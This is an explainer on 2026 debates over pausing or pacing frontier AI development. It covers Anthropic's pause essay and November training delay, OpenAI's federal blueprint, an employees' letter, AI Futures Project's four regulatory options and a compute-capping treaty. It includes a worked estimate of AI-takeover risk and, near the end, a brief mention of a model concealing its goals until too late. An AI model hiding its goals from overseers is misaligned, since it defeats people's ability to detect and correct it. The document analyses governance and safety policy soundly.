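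The essay says that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it doesn't propose any. Such rules would be hard to write for self-improvement. For example, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). This figure measures how much work AI does, but human decisions or a lack of chips could still be holding research back.

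Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* notes that Anthropic would keep building until others agreed to stop. That is consistent with Anthropic's argument about rivals, but it means the company would give up nothing unless the proposal succeeded.

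### OpenAI and the employees' letter

OpenAI gave a different answer in its federal blueprint, dated 2 June and published just before Anthropic's essay. The blueprint argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI development and that democratic governments should set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented the essay and the blueprint as rival approaches.

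Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions are closer than they look, since Anthropic also wanted governments involved and OpenAI said the same month that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. But OpenAI's blueprint had no pause trigger. A federal body would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the body missed its deadline. OpenAI later called for mandatory national rules based on capability. It also wrote that if it couldn't meet certain safety standards without slowing its progress, safety should come first.

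On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that the statement had 1,224 signatures and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

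The letter called for the ability to slow down but didn't name a capability that should trigger a slowdown. Leaving that out probably helped it attract so many signatures, since people who disagree about when to stop can still agree that stopping should be possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the pressures against slowing down. Roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and many policymakers fear losing the lead to China.

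### Four ways to slow American companies

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the letter, is much more specific. The group, which makes forecasts about advanced AI, proposed four options for US regulation:

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | Companies use all their computing to serve customers, so none is left for training | People could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies could store up data for later training |
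| Computing quotas | For example, at least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research, leaving 5% for improving models | Some safety research also improves capability |
| Older models for AI research | Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help build new ones | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| A limit on risk | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a maximum | The estimates are subjective, and a government could misuse them against a company it disliked |

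The first two options would cost companies less than switching off the chips, because they could keep earning money from existing models. Both options also need rules against obvious evasion. For instance, a company could ask a customer to generate training data and then buy it, so the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

The group thinks a limit on risk would be best if a government could run it well, because companies could continue whenever they had a strong safety argument. Its example shows how far this is from ordinary safety regulation. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month for 17 months, the total risk would be

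1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The group chose these figures for illustration, from a scenario in which going at full speed carries a 75% risk. Few people would accept a 40% chance of catastrophe as the goal of a safety law, but the group assumed that the US was acting alone and trying to stay ahead of China.

The quotas are measured in computing, but the group would decide when to impose them based on capability. It would start slowing development aggressively at around the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. No company will ever face that choice, so someone would have to estimate when the milestone had been reached. Team members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive limits would be worthwhile now, but all favour trying out moderate ones.

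The same min(P, L) limit applies to countries. The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind the US but would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A US pause could therefore gain about a year, while an international agreement might gain many.

### A treaty that counts computing

A treaty could avoid arguments about capability by limiting training compute directly. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI soon, proposed this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the FLOP used in each training run, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

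The reason for counting compute is that governments don't trust each other. If China reported that one of its models had failed a capability test, the US would need access to the model to check, and neither government would want to give the other's experts that access. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without seeing a model's weights.

A fixed computing limit would become less effective as methods improved, so the proposal also bans some AI research. That ban is much harder to verify than a limit on data centres, because a few people can improve an algorithm in an ordinary office. Computing limits would work best if they gave researchers a few years to develop better capability tests and were tightened or relaxed according to the results.

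Breaking a treaty could also be dangerous. AI Futures Project warns that a long agreement might leave large stocks of chips that nobody is using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, countries could start using them all for this at once, and AI could then progress faster than if they had never paused.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Nobody had agreed on a collective trigger by 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, so the company could improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic would continue smaller-scale research but had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

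As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. AI Futures Project's third option is similar, but was for nine months.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay. A small effect makes sense because other companies didn't stop and Anthropic's researchers could keep working. The direct benefit may come mostly from any security and alignment improvements Anthropic makes in the meantime.

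The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without having promised to. It is weaker evidence that companies will make larger sacrifices. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The six-week delay is a borderline case, and Anthropic chose both its timing and its length.

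### What would change people's minds

People in this debate mostly agree that AI could become dangerous and that a well-run global slowdown would be useful. They disagree partly about whether rivals would also slow down. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if they all slowed down but each company loses by slowing alone. If so, a reliable agreement would be enough to get them to slow down.

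Karnofsky rejects this description because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would take advantage of any unilateral slowdown. If those companies would also rather race than pause together, a voluntary agreement won't restrain them, and a government would have to force them to pause. Rivals have copied one another's safeguards, as OpenAI may have done after Anthropic strengthened its biological protections, but adding filters sets a company back much less than losing training time. A better test would be whether any large competitor matches Anthropic's November delay.

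People also disagree about whether evidence would persuade governments in time. Those who expect a clear warning can wait for it, while those who expect a long period of ambiguous evidence must either pause on weak evidence or accept the risk. The answer could differ by capability. Governments responded within weeks to demonstrations of hacking, but there might be no comparable demonstration of a model concealing its goals until it was too late to respond.

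How a pause can be verified depends on who takes part. AI Futures Project thinks that, within the US, auditors with extensive access to a handful of companies would be enough to start now, if backed by strong penalties and protection for whistleblowers. Verifying an agreement with China would also require detecting hidden data centres and dealing with governments that can tamper with monitoring equipment. The group wants engineers to quickly develop hardware for this, such as devices that monitor the connections between chips to confirm that a data centre is running existing models instead of training new ones.
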